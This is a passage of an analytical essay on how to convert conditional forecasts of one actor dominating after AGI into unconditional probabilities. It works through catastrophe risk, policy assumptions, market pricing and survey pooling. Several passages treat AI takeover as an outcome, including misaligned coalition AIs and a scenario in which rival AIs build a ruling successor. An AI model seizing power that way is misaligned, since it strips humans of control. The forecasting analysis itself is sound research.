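Jurkovic's odds of a bid are 2 to 1. A bid has a 1/4 chance of avoiding catastrophe, a third of cooperation's 3/4 chance, so his odds of dominance given no catastrophe are 2 to 3, or 40 per cent. If both paths were equally dangerous, s/t would be 1 and his estimate given no catastrophe would equal the chance of a bid, 67 per cent, however great the danger.

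The table keeps the chance of a bid at two thirds and varies the dangers.

| Catastrophe after a bid | Catastrophe after cooperation | Catastrophe overall | One nation dominates, no catastrophe | One nation dominates, given no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 67% |
| 3% | 1% | 2% | 65% | 66% |
| 50% | 25% | 42% | 33% | 57% |
| 75% | 25% | 58% | 17% | 40% |
| 75% | 7% | 52% | 17% | 35% |
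| 25% | 75% | 42% | 50% | 86% |

In the second row, catastrophe is three times as likely after a bid as under cooperation, but the conditional estimate stays close to 67 per cent because the chances of survival, 97 and 99 per cent, are nearly equal. Assuming survival therefore makes little difference to the estimate of a forecaster who thinks catastrophe is unlikely on both paths.

The third and fourth rows show that someone who becomes more optimistic about AI safety should often raise their estimate of human domination. If Jurkovic came to think that half of all bids, rather than a quarter, avoid catastrophe, his narrow count would double to 33 per cent. If he also thought that every catastrophe was a takeover by one AI, his wide count would stay at 75 per cent, because the same bids would end with one dominant actor.

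There are good reasons to think bids are more dangerous. A race leaves little room for safety work, and Jurkovic also mentions misuse and the danger that rivals will respond with threats, sabotage or pre-emptive attacks. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 per cent under the best-supported of its five plans and at 75 per cent if developers make almost no dedicated effort. The plans are ranked by how much effort and support safety gets, not by who ends up with power, so they match Jurkovic's two paths only loosely. The fifth row of the table still uses the 7 per cent as a more hopeful figure for cooperation, which lowers the estimate given no catastrophe to 35 per cent.

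Cooperation also has dangers. In Matolcsi's version, a coalition that wants a stable peace must give its AIs enough military power to defeat any member that breaks away. If those AIs turned out to be misaligned, people could not defeat them either. A coalition would have more time than a racing state to make its AIs trustworthy, but it might also have to meet a higher standard. A balance among many AI systems could be worse still, since AI Impacts lists destructive competition between them as a separate route to catastrophe. Someone persuaded by these arguments might choose an estimate closer to the last row, where surviving worlds are overwhelmingly unipolar.

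The two-thirds estimate is also uncertain, though another group's is similar. The AI Futures Project gives 40 per cent to a pair of plans in which the United States and China race at nearly full speed, and 30 per cent to one that Matolcsi considers worse, for a total of 70 per cent on the less cooperative futures. But a country might race only to avoid falling behind, rather than to dominate. The project's scenarios for both racing plans end in war between the two countries. Matolcsi thinks such a war could leave one winner, wreck both sides' AI programmes, or frighten both into stopping. Only the first would be unipolar.

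### How much catastrophe to put back

If a source gives only an estimate that assumes no catastrophe, readers have to find a probability of catastrophe elsewhere. One possible source is a February 2026 survey of people attending the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. The survey asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 per cent.

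Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 per cent chance that one actor will dominate if there is no catastrophe. The table shows the overall chance of dominance for different probabilities of catastrophe. It assumes that the 40 per cent covers only human-controlled actors and that no human actor dominates before a catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe | Where the figure comes from | Narrow count | Wide count, one AI rules after a fifth of catastrophes | Wide count, one AI rules after all of them |
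|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Metaculus, extinction within five years of AGI | 39% | 40% | 41% |
| 10% | Machine learning researchers, top of their range for extinction | 36% | 38% | 46% |
| 25% | Summit attendees, median | 30% | 35% | 55% |
| 34% | Summit attendees, mean | 26% | 33% | 60% |
| 58% | Jurkovic | 17% | 28% | 75% |

A higher risk of catastrophe always lowers the narrow count, but it can raise or lower the wide count. It raises the wide count if one AI rules after more than 40 per cent of catastrophes, and lowers it if one AI rules after fewer. At exactly 40 per cent the risk makes no difference, because one actor is then equally likely to dominate with or without a catastrophe.

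The rows don't all describe the same kind of catastrophe. The 2 per cent is the forecast of 142 people who answered will_aldred's (2024) *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* It covers only extinction within five years, and a forecaster who correctly predicts extinction won't be alive to receive credit. The five-year window may not matter much, as another Metaculus question gave the same 2 per cent to AI reducing the human population below 5,000 before 2100. The 10 per cent is also for extinction alone. AI Impacts reports that the median machine learning researcher in a large survey gave human-level AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, depending on the question.

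An extinction forecast does not count futures in which an AI rules over living people. An estimate "given no extinction" may therefore already include domination by an AI, in which case the 39 per cent in the first row would be most of the wide count rather than the narrow count. To use an extinction forecast properly, we need to know how often an AI takeover kills everyone. If it did so a quarter of the time, and extinction had no other cause, a 2 per cent chance of extinction would mean an 8 per cent chance of takeover. The first row would then change to 37 per cent for the narrow count and 45 per cent for the wide one.

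The Summit question has the opposite problem, because "permanent human disempowerment" can cover too much. One respondent did not count futures in which considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if today's kind of human was gone. Another put extinction below 10 per cent but gave disempowerment a significant chance, and thought it might not be bad. A third excluded deliberately handing the future to a successor species that shared many human values. Matolcsi hopes for a coalition that gives its AIs an unbreakable monopoly on force. Some respondents could count that as disempowerment and others as a success.

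The narrow count may leave out permanent human dictatorships. If a few people ruled everyone else forever, most of humanity would be disempowered, so some respondents may have included this outcome in the 25 points. They were probably aware of the risk, since 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for preventing AI-enabled takeovers by humans. If such dictatorships make up 5 of the 25 points, the narrow count should include them and rises from 30 to 35 per cent. The wide maximum stays at 55 per cent because it already treats all 25 points as domination by one actor.

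The attendees are also an unusual group, because most people who spend their careers on existential risk have already decided that the risk is large. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with a particular circle of researchers, which he guessed represents about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject. The organisers accepted that an event on existential risk selects for people concerned about it, but did not accept that its reading material had swayed the answers much. The 25 per cent is a fair summary of what these 59 people think, so it is reasonable to pair it with a forecast by someone from the same circle, but it would be strange to pair it with a forecast by Metaculus users.

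### Catastrophes before AGI

The Summit question wasn't limited to AI, so its 25 per cent also covers engineered pandemics, nuclear war and anything else that could end or cripple humanity. One respondent attributed most of their probability to effects such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. A pandemic that killed everyone in 2029 would leave nobody to build AGI or dominate, whereas a catastrophe that AGI causes in 2035 may itself be the event in which one actor takes over.

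The last term of the formula should therefore apply only to catastrophes caused by AGI. If 5 of the 25 percentage points of catastrophe risk come before AGI and AGI causes the other 20, the wide maximum falls from 55 to 50 per cent and the narrow count stays at 30 per cent.

Some disasters before AGI don't count as catastrophes but still affect a forecast with a deadline. *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* treats global nuclear war as a delay. It might set civilisation back by decades or centuries, but Jurkovic thinks survivors would probably face much the same choice later. But the shared event has to happen before 2100, so a delay of a century would rule it out. A 6 per cent chance of such a war would lower his estimate from 17 per cent to about 16.

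The adjustment could be larger, because the war may be about AI. Jurkovic imagines intelligence officials telling their government that within three months a rival will have superintelligence and be able to disable the government's nuclear weapons. He expects tensions worse than at any point in the Cold War, with more accidents and possibly a deliberate first strike. Such wars would be most likely when one country was about to dominate, so they would prevent more unipolar outcomes than multipolar ones.

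The conversion can also subtract the same disasters twice. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 should already allow for anything that stops people from building it, including extinction. Multiplying by 80 per cent and then by the chance of no catastrophe of any kind would double-count the 5 percentage points of catastrophe risk that fall before AGI.

Counting futures avoids this. Out of 100 futures, AGI arrives in 80, and the 5 catastrophes that happen before AGI are among the other 20. AGI causes a catastrophe in 20 of the 80, which leaves 60. Suppose a human-controlled actor dominates in 40 per cent of those 60. Ignoring domination without AGI, the narrow count is then 24 per cent, and the wide count is at most 44 per cent, which includes all 20 AGI catastrophes. Applying the full 25 per cent risk to all 80 futures would give the same narrow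 count, but only because a quarter of 80 happens to be 20. If 10 of the 25 percentage points came before AGI, AGI would cause 15 catastrophes and leave 65 futures, so the narrow count would be 26 per cent and the wide count at most 41 per cent.

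## Estimates that state no condition

Ana, the commuter, says she has a 90 per cent chance of finishing next month's marathon in under four hours. She states no condition, but she is assuming that the race goes ahead and that she starts it. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a storm cancels the race and a 10 per cent chance that an injury beforehand keeps her out, her unconditional probability is about 77 per cent (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90). She wouldn't accept that her 90 per cent was wrong, because she meant her chance if she ran.

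To judge how likely one actor is to dominate, AI forecasters picture the world after somebody has built very powerful AI, usually with a government that allowed it. They give everything in that starting picture a probability of 100 per cent without deciding to.

### Anthis's 75 per cent

Anthis put the probability of a single superintelligence at 65 per cent until February 2023, when he raised it to 70, and he raised it again to 75 in November 2024. Both times he did so because he had come to expect AGI sooner. This reason is consistent with two readings of the estimate. If the 75 per cent allows for the chance that nobody ever builds a superintelligence, an earlier date for AGI makes it more likely that somebody will. If it assumes that somebody builds one, he may think that early AGI favours a single system.

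The table shows what each reading implies, depending on how likely superintelligence is to arrive.

| Chance that superintelligence ever arrives | Unconditional probability, if the 75% presupposes superintelligence | Probability given superintelligence, if the 75% allows for none |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 73% | 77% |
| 90% | 68% | 83% |
| 80% | 60% | 94% |
| 75% | 56% | 100% |
| 60% | 45% | impossible |
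| 40% | 30% | impossible |

The top row uses Anthis's 97 per cent for superintelligence being possible under the known laws of physics, which is the highest probability he can give to somebody building one. He also gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2032, so he presumably thinks superintelligence is very likely to come eventually, and for him the two readings differ by only a few points. The choice of reading matters far more to a reader who doubts that superintelligence will ever come. Someone who gives it a 40 per cent chance and adopts Anthis's 75 per cent should arrive at 30 per cent (0.40 × 0.75). This is still the probability of Anthis's event, one AI stronger than any single government, which only overlaps with the shared event.

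Anthis explains in a footnote why he conditions other forecasts on "no AGI or population collapse". He thinks superintelligence would very quickly lead to technologies such as fusion and cultured meat, so without the condition his forecasts about them would mostly be forecasts about AGI. He also thinks these technologies would be unlikely to appear for decades after a collapse to below about a billion people. His forecast of a single superintelligence doesn't include either condition. It could hardly assume "no AGI", but it could have excluded a population collapse, which would presumably delay AI as well as fusion.

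Leaving out a condition can raise or lower an estimate. Anthis gives 70 per cent to AGI not leading to the extinction of human society. If nobody ever builds AGI, that statement is true, but the statement about a single superintelligence is false. Suppose AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving. If the 70 per cent already covers futures without AGI, his chance of extinction given AGI is 37.5 per cent (0.30 / 0.80). If it presupposes AGI, his unconditional chance of extinction from AGI is 24 per cent (0.30 × 0.80). He also gives 25 per cent to humanity going extinct before 2100 from any cause, which is closer to 24 per cent than to the 30 per cent unconditional chance under the first reading. This is only weak evidence that he presupposes AGI, because that forecast has a deadline and counts mind uploads as survivors.

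Anthis's 75 per cent is clearly not conditional on a fast takeoff, because he gives a 70 per cent chance that takeoff will be slower than the midpoint of the debate as it stood in 2021. Even if a faster takeoff always produced a single superintelligence, it would account for only 30 of the 75 percentage points. The other 45 must come from slower takeoffs, so he must give a single superintelligence at least a 64 per cent chance in those cases (0.45 / 0.70). In the toy model of takeoff, a three-year takeoff gives a 64 per cent chance only if the mean lead is about 40 months, far more than most people expect any developer to have. Anthis may count a takeoff of a few months as "slower than the midpoint", or he may think a winner needs a much smaller lead.

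His list is also inconsistent about the time between AGI and superintelligence. The main table puts the probability of a gap of less than a year at 77 per cent, but according to the change log, he lowered the probability of "at least a year" from 77 to 67 per cent in March 2026. The log is probably right, because a gap of at least a year fits his expectation of a slower takeoff.

### What a market price leaves out

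The 64 per cent on Manifold's market for the same sentence came from only 18 traders. The market's page listed a sum of 321 mana, the site's play money, when the site was offering new users 1,000. The market closes in 2300.

Anthis told the traders that the answer is yes if the first superintelligence becomes more powerful than any government before a second one is created. Someone who bets on "no" because they expect several superintelligences to balance one another can collect fairly soon after those systems arrive, but someone who bets on "no" because they think superintelligence will never come may have to wait until 2300. Few people will tie up even play money for that long, so the price mostly reflects futures in which superintelligence does arrive. If the price of 64 per cent is best read as conditional on arrival, an 80 per cent chance of arrival makes the unconditional estimate 51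 per cent.

The price also depends on somebody being left to collect. A bet is worth only what the winner can get from it, so traders should ignore futures in which they are dead or the site is gone. Let s be the chance that a winner can collect if one superintelligence dominates, and t the chance if it doesn't. The price then satisfies

odds implied by the price = odds the trader believes × s/t.

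A trader who agrees with Anthis puts the odds at 3 to 1. If she expects to be around to spend her winnings in 53 per cent of the futures with a single superintelligence and 90 per cent of the others, her fair price is 64 per cent. This effect could explain the whole 11-point gap between Anthis and the market without any difference of belief, though there is no sign that the 18 traders reasoned this way. In a market on human extinction, s is zero, so the fair price of "yes" is zero whatever anyone believes.

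The delay before a market pays out also affects whether a trade is worthwhile. If mana could earn r a year in other markets, a payout of 1 mana after n years is worth d = 1/(1 + r)ⁿ today. A trader with probability P should buy "yes" only below Pd and "no" only when the price of "yes" is above 1 − (1 − P)d. If P is 75 per cent, r is 5 per cent and the payout is 25 years away, she has no reason to trade at any price between 22 and 93 per cent. If the payout is six years away, the range is 56 to 81 per cent. Someone who shares Anthis's view exactly could therefore reasonably decline to trade at 64 per cent.

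Traders have noticed both problems. On Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, a market on different futures for AI, one comment describes an outcome as "hard to collect mana on", and another links to a market meant to gauge the risk-free interest rate over different periods. Real money would not remove either effect and would probably strengthen the second, because it can earn interest almost anywhere. A single superintelligence might also make money worthless, or make a small holding enormously valuable, and traders who expect either should count it in s.

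### Assumptions about policy

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project gave its dates "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". By November, Lifland and colleagues gave the condition as "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A recession or a war over Taiwan could violate the August condition but not the November one, since neither is a deliberate slowdown of AI. The opening of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moves Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 without stating a condition. Anyone tracking how these forecasts have shifted over the year has to assume that the condition stayed the same.

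Conditions also get lost when people repeat a forecast. Lifland and colleagues state their condition in brackets in the text of the November update, but the title says only that it looks like the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 after all. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo saying much the same without the condition, so its readers would reasonably take the prediction as unconditional.

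Several laboratories paused training or delayed releases in 2026, which already puts the condition in some doubt. Pauses of a few weeks may not be "substantial", but they show that the pace depends on more than technical feasibility. The forecasters may also affect the pace. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they published late partly because they were finishing a post on domestic regulation. If their warnings persuade governments to act, the dates will turn out wrong, but the conditional forecast may still have been right.

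Removing the condition takes the probability of a slowdown and the chance of dominance after one. Who slows down matters too. If only the leading company pauses, its rivals catch up. If everyone pauses under an agreement, the lead may survive, but inspectors make a secret bid for power harder. Suppose a forecaster gives one actor a 40 per cent chance of dominating at full speed, 25 per cent if the leader slows down alone, and 15 per cent if everyone does, and that these three cases have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Then

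P(U) = 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 0.33.

Some forecasters have already done this step. In March 2026 Anthis moved his median date for AGI from 2036 to 2032, partly because there had been no large-scale slowdown in AI development, so his 2036 estimate must have allowed for one. *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* allows for a global moratorium but predicts that it would delay superintelligence by a few decades at most. A delay of that length would affect a forecast for 2030 much more than one for 2100.

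Two estimates can also appear to disagree because one of them rests on an unstated policy condition. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50 per cent, while Lifland and colleagues call it likely. Suppose the numbers are 45 and 60 per cent, and that a slowdown would cut the chance to 5 per cent. If Mowshowitz allowed for a slowdown and they did not, a 27 per cent chance of one would explain the whole gap (0.60 × 0.73 + 0.05 × 0.27 ≈ 0.45). But he adds separately that timelines would lengthen if laboratories or governments held AI back, so he probably left slowdowns out of his estimate too, in which case he does disagree with them slightly.

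### Learning that it happened and making it happen

Suppose a forecaster says that one actor has a 50 per cent chance of dominating if the US government takes over a leading AI laboratory. She might mean the probability she would assign if she read about a takeover in tomorrow's newspaper, or the probability that would follow if she could order a takeover herself.

The forecaster would learn more from the newspaper report than the fact of the takeover, because governments don't seize companies at random. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, includes an example. In "Arms race", the leading American company shows security officials a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software. A Chinese competitor is close behind, so the President brings the top three laboratories into a secret government project. Someone who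 learned of the project could infer that AI had become militarily important, which makes domination more likely, and that a rival was close, which makes it less likely. CFG also suggests that a large lead would make it easier for governments to intervene. If that is the usual cause, news of a takeover is a sign of a large lead. If the forecaster ordered the takeover herself, she would learn none of this, and her order would not change the laboratory's lead.

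Here are 1,000 imagined futures, sorted by whether a laboratory makes a dramatic breakthrough and whether the government takes over.

| | Futures | One actor dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough, takeover | 300 | 180 |
| Breakthrough, no takeover | 100 | 30 |
| No breakthrough, takeover | 60 | 6 |
| No breakthrough, no takeover | 540 | 27 |

One actor dominates in 186 of the 360 futures with a takeover (52 per cent) and in 57 of the other 640 (9 per cent). The takeover causes only part of this 43-point gap, because most takeovers follow a breakthrough, which makes domination more likely anyway. If the government took over in all 1,000 futures, one actor would dominate in 60 per cent of the 400 with a breakthrough and 10 per cent of the rest, or 300 altogether. If it never took over, the total would be 150, so the takeover itself adds 15 percentage points.

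Statisticians write the newspaper version as P(U | X) and the version with an order as P(U | do(X)). A government deciding what to do needs the second, but only the first belongs in the law of total probability, which groups futures by what happens in them. The 52 per cent describes the 360 futures with a takeover, most of which also have a breakthrough. The 30 per cent describes all 1,000 futures after someone has imposed a takeover on them, so it doesn't apply to that group of 360. Putting the imposed figures into the formula gives 20 per cent (0.36 × 0.30 + 0.64 × 0.15), when the true total is 24. The two versions agree only if whatever decides X is unrelated to U, as when a government picks laboratories to seize by lottery.

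This also affects forecasts that assume no slowdown. The AI Futures Project seems to mean the imposed kind of condition, since it asks how fast AI could advance if nobody held it back. But people are most likely to slow AI when it is advancing alarmingly fast. Suppose that AI would reach some milestone by a given date in 60 of 100 futures if nobody interfered. Governments or companies prevent this in 30 of those 60 by slowing AI, and they also slow AI in 4 of the other 40. The milestone arrives in 30 futures and no slowdown happens in 66, so the chance of the milestone given no slowdown is 45 per cent (30 / 66), not 60. Multiplying 60 per cent by the 66 per cent chance of no slowdown gives 40 per cent, but the correct chance of reaching the milestone is 30 per cent.

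### Scenarios without probabilities

Much of what people read about AI and power comes as stories without probabilities. CFG considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously.

Its five scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms race and Take-off, each with two endings. A single ruler clearly emerges in only one ending, "Loss of control", in which rival AI systems negotiate and then build a successor that rules the world. In another, "The cognitive revolution", a de facto world government is emerging with AI's help, and "Hot war" stops before anyone has won. It would be meaningless to convert these outcomes into a probability of 10 per cent (one ending in ten), 30 per cent (three endings in ten) or 20 per cent (one scenario in five).

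The way CFG chose the scenarios shows why. It began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors, which give 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios, partly to avoid overwhelming readers. It left out the case in which powerful open-weight models (models anyone can download) exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more to policymakers. After experts commented on a draft, it gave "Arms race" a second ending, in which the powers balance one another. If the draft had nine endings, this change lowered the share with a single ruler from one in nine to one in ten, although nobody had come to think a single ruler less likely.

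Counting scenarios by different people is no better, because writers have reasons to prefer some stories to others. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* notes that plausible scenarios with short timelines lean heavily towards one actor, either because government and laboratories merge or because an AI breaks out. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* finds that many scenarios assume a single ruling AI without arguing for it. Writers who copied the same few premises from each other would produce this pattern whether or not the premises were true. A plot with one central AI is also easier to write, as Yudkowsky and Soares admitted of theirs.

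A detailed scenario is also very unlikely to come true exactly as told. If each of CFG's nine questions had an obvious answer that was 80 per cent likely, independently of the others, all nine would be right only 13 per cent of the time. Adding dates and named companies lowers the probability to almost nothing. A scenario may still get the pace of events roughly right, and in August the AI Futures Project judged that real events were moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. But this is weak evidence about whether the scenario's ending is right.

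Readers who want a probability from scenarios have to supply their own weights. Suppose a reader gives 30 per cent to futures like Take-off and thinks half of them end with one actor dominating. She gives 20 per cent to futures like Arms race, where she thinks a quarter end that way, and 40 per cent to the other three types, where she thinks 2 per cent do. Together, these give about a 21 per cent chance that one actor dominates. The remaining 10 per cent is for futures unlike any of the five types, including combinations that CFG discarded. Depending on how many of those end with one actor dominating, her total could be anywhere from 21 to 31 per cent.

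### Asking the forecaster

A few questions will usually bring out a condition that a forecaster has left unstated:

- What happens in the futures where your prediction is wrong?
- If you learned that nobody would build superintelligence this century, would your number fall to zero, or would the question stop making sense?
- Did you allow for governments or companies slowing AI down?
- Does the outcome still count if everyone is dead, or if an AI is in charge?
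- When you supposed that something would happen, did you imagine hearing about it or ordering it?
- By what date?

Some forecasters state their assumptions. *AI risk reward a simple model* assumes that we have "something we'd call AGI", then divides the future into a world with a few top agents (19 per cent) and a world with many (81 per cent). It treats heavy regulation that prevents superhuman AI as a separate possibility. "Few" means one to five, so 19 per cent is the maximum probability of exactly one top agent.

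The best way to find an estimate's unstated condition is usually to ask the forecaster what happens if the prediction is wrong, because people find it easier to describe a future than to recall what they assumed. Suppose a forecaster gives a 75 per cent chance of a single superintelligence. If she says that the other 25 futures in every 100 all contain several, she has assumed that somebody builds one. If she says that 10 contain several and 15 contain none, her 75 per cent is unconditional, and her chance of a single superintelligence given that any exists is 88 per cent (75 / 85).

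## Converting the answers of groups

An individual forecaster can explain her assumptions if asked, but a survey usually reports one average or median per question. These summaries cannot be combined the way one person's answers can.

Ann thinks AGI has a 90 per cent chance of arriving this century, and that dominance has a 20 per cent chance if it does. Bob's figures are 10 per cent and 80 per cent. Ignoring dominance without AGI, Ann's unconditional probability of dominance is 18 per cent and Bob's is 8 per cent, an average of 13 per cent. But a survey of the two would report averages of 50 per cent for AGI and 50 per cent for dominance given AGI. Multiplying those gives 25 per cent, which is nearly twice the correct average and higher than either person's own estimate.

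The product is too high because Bob's 80 per cent makes up half of the average conditional, although he thinks the situation it describes has only one chance in ten of arising. If x is each person's probability for the condition and y their conditional estimate, then

average of xy = (average of x) × (average of y) + covariance of x and y.

The covariance is positive if people who give a high x also tend to give a high y, and negative if they tend to give a low y. Ann is 40 points above the average on AGI and 30 below it on dominance, while Bob is 40 below and 30 above, so the covariance is −0.12. Adding it to the product of the averages, 0.25, gives 0.13. If the people surest of AGI were also the surest of dominance, the product of the averages would be too low.

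The remedy is to convert each person's answers before pooling them. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) to find how much of the risk of global catastrophe experts attribute to AI. It calculated each respondent's ratio of AI risk to total risk and then took the median, which was 67 per cent if AI advances rapidly. Dividing the published median for AI, 10 per cent, by the median for all causes, 15 per cent, happens to give the same result, but nobody could have known the two methods would agree without the individual answers.

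### Why medians are worse

One absurd answer hardly moves a median, and medians can be converted from dates to probabilities. For example, if the median respondent thinks an event is as likely as not to happen by 2035, the median probability for 2035 is 50 per cent. However, the medians for a set of outcomes may not add up to 100 per cent, even when each person's answers do. Here are three imaginary forecasters who divide 100 per cent among three outcomes.

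| | Human-controlled actor dominates | AI dominates on its own | Nobody dominates | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 60% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Elif | 10% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Femi | 20% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| Median | 20% | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 30% | 23% | 47% | 53% |

The three outcomes cover every possible future, but their medians add up to 70 per cent. Adding the medians for the first two outcomes gives a wide count of 30 per cent, while the median of the forecasters' own wide counts is 60 per cent. Both methods give 53 per cent with averages.

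*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) sets out a theorem that Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved. It covers formulas that set a group's probability for each event using only the members' probabilities for that event, and that keep any probability all the members agree on. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the only such formulas that always produce coherent probabilities are weighted averages with the same weights for every event. The median meets the first two requirements but isn't a weighted average, so it gives incoherent probabilities for some groups, and a more elaborate kind of median would not fix this.

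Conversion before pooling still makes sense for medians, because the median of everyone's unconditional probabilities describes a typical forecaster, though it can't be added to other medians. The choice between median and mean can also change the result by itself. By January 2025, 135 people had answered Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, which covers events that cause at least 100 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Their median was 75 per cent and their mean was 64 per cent.

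### What averaging keeps and what it loses

Statisticians call averaging a group's probabilities "linear pooling". It agrees with the law of total probability. As *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) describes, a group gets the same probability for an event whether it pools first and then adds up the cases, or each member adds up the cases before the group pools.

A group's estimate can depend on whether you average its members' probabilities before or after updating on a condition. Suppose Ann and Bob each update on the arrival of AGI and then put the probability of dominance at 20 and 80 per cent. Their average is 50 per cent. Suppose instead that they average their probabilities before updating, and that the averages are 50 per cent for AGI and 13 per cent for AGI with dominance. Updating on the arrival of AGI then gives a 26 per cent probability of dominance (0.13 /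 0.50).

Geometric pooling has the opposite properties. It multiplies two people's probabilities for each separate outcome and takes the square root (the cube root for three people, and so on), then scales the results to add up to 100 per cent. For AGI with dominance, the square root of 0.18 × 0.08 is 0.12. The result is also 0.12 for AGI without dominance, and 0.30 for no AGI. These add up to 0.54, and dividing each by 0.54 gives the last column.

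| | Ann | Bob | Average | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, one actor dominates | 18% | 8% | 13% | 22% |
| AGI, nobody dominates | 72% | 2% | 37% | 22% |
| No AGI | 10% | 90% | 50% | 56% |
| Dominance given AGI | 20% | 80% | 26% | 50% |

The geometric pool gives dominance 50 per cent given AGI, the same result Ann and Bob would get by updating first and then pooling their 20 and 80 per cent geometrically. But it gives dominance overall 22 per cent, which is higher than either Ann's or Bob's figure. If the survey had offered only "dominance" and "no dominance", the same method would have given 12 per cent. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) give a smaller example in *Opinion Pooling*. Two people each give "no rain" 50 per cent, but the geometric pool gives it 52 because they divide the other half differently between heavy and light rain. Whoever writes the survey could therefore change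 the result by splitting one answer into two. Averaging doesn't have this problem, which Dietrich and List count as a practical argument for it.

Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, showed that under certain technical conditions only the geometric pool gives the same result whether the group pools before or after updating. No formula has both this property and averaging's, except one that adopts a single member's opinions and ignores everyone else's. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, surveyed this literature and questioned whether a pool should have to pass such tests. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports their objection, which the statistician Dennis Lindley also made, that a pool is not any individual's belief and so need not behave like one.

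Averaging is the better choice for converting estimates, because the conversion consists of adding up cases. But the average conditional probability in a survey report, 50 per cent in this example, doesn't match the average total. The matching figure is 26 per cent, which we get by weighting each person's conditional probability by how strongly they expected the condition. Ann gets nine times Bob's weight (0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.26). Elkin and Pettigrew, who credit this result to Raiffa, find the weighting reasonable. If two people are equally expert on a horse race and one was much more confident in yesterday's winner, it seems fair to trust that person more once yesterday's result is known.

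The argument is less convincing for AGI, since someone can be right about computer science and naive about armies. If Ann researches AI and Bob studies international politics, a reader might multiply Ann's 90 per cent for AGI by Bob's 80 per cent for what follows it, which gives 72 per cent. This figure is defensible, but it is the reader's own estimate, and neither Ann nor Bob believes anything close to it. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2014) develops a related approach, in which a group first pools its opinions on "basic" events and then uses the results to constrain the rest.

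### When a survey publishes only summaries

Most surveys do not publish individual answers, so conversions have to use group figures. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance. If such an event does occur by then, experts put the chance of it happening by 2035 at 50 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a 31 per cent chance of such an event by 2035. Superforecasters gave 70 and 50 per cent, which makes 35 per cent. The product is the full probability because any event that happens by 2035 has also happened by 2050.

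The 31 per cent is still an approximation. If the 62 and 50 were averages, the covariance could move the true average anywhere between two limits:

max(0, average x + average y − 1) ≤ average of xy ≤ the smaller of the two averages.

The upper limit holds because no person's product can exceed either of the numbers multiplied. The lower limit holds because (1 − x)(1 − y) is never negative, so xy is at least x + y − 1 for every person. For 62 and 50 per cent, the limits are 12 and 50 per cent if those figures are means. If they are medians, the upper limit is still 50 per cent, but the lower limit drops to zero. For example, about half the experts might think a major harm is very likely but won't happen before 2036, while the rest think it almost certainly won't happen but would come before 2036 if it did. The median of their unconditional answers could then be close to zero.

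Answers like these are unlikely, and knowing how spread out the answers are narrows the range a lot. The covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations. If the answers to both questions had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of the experts' individual products would have to lie within four points of the product of their average answers, so between 27 and 35 per cent. Survey organisers who don't want to publish every answer could at least publish the standard deviations.

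The covariance is probably positive here, because someone who thinks AI is very dangerous will expect harm both to happen and to happen soon. For example, two experts might each assume a constant yearly risk from mid-2026, with the first giving the event a 90 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2050 and the second 34 per cent. If it does happen by then, the chance that it happens by the end of 2035 is 66 per cent for the first expert and 44 per cent for the second. Their unconditional probabilities for 2035 are therefore 59 and 15 per cent, which average 37 per cent, while multiplying their average answers to the two questions gives 34 per cent.

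The wording creates more uncertainty. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the condition only as the event "occurring", which could mean by 2050 or ever. If it means ever, the 50 per cent has to be multiplied by the chance of a major harm ever occurring, which is between 62 and 100 per cent. Even a perfectly consistent expert who gave these answers could therefore mean anything from 31 to 50 per cent.

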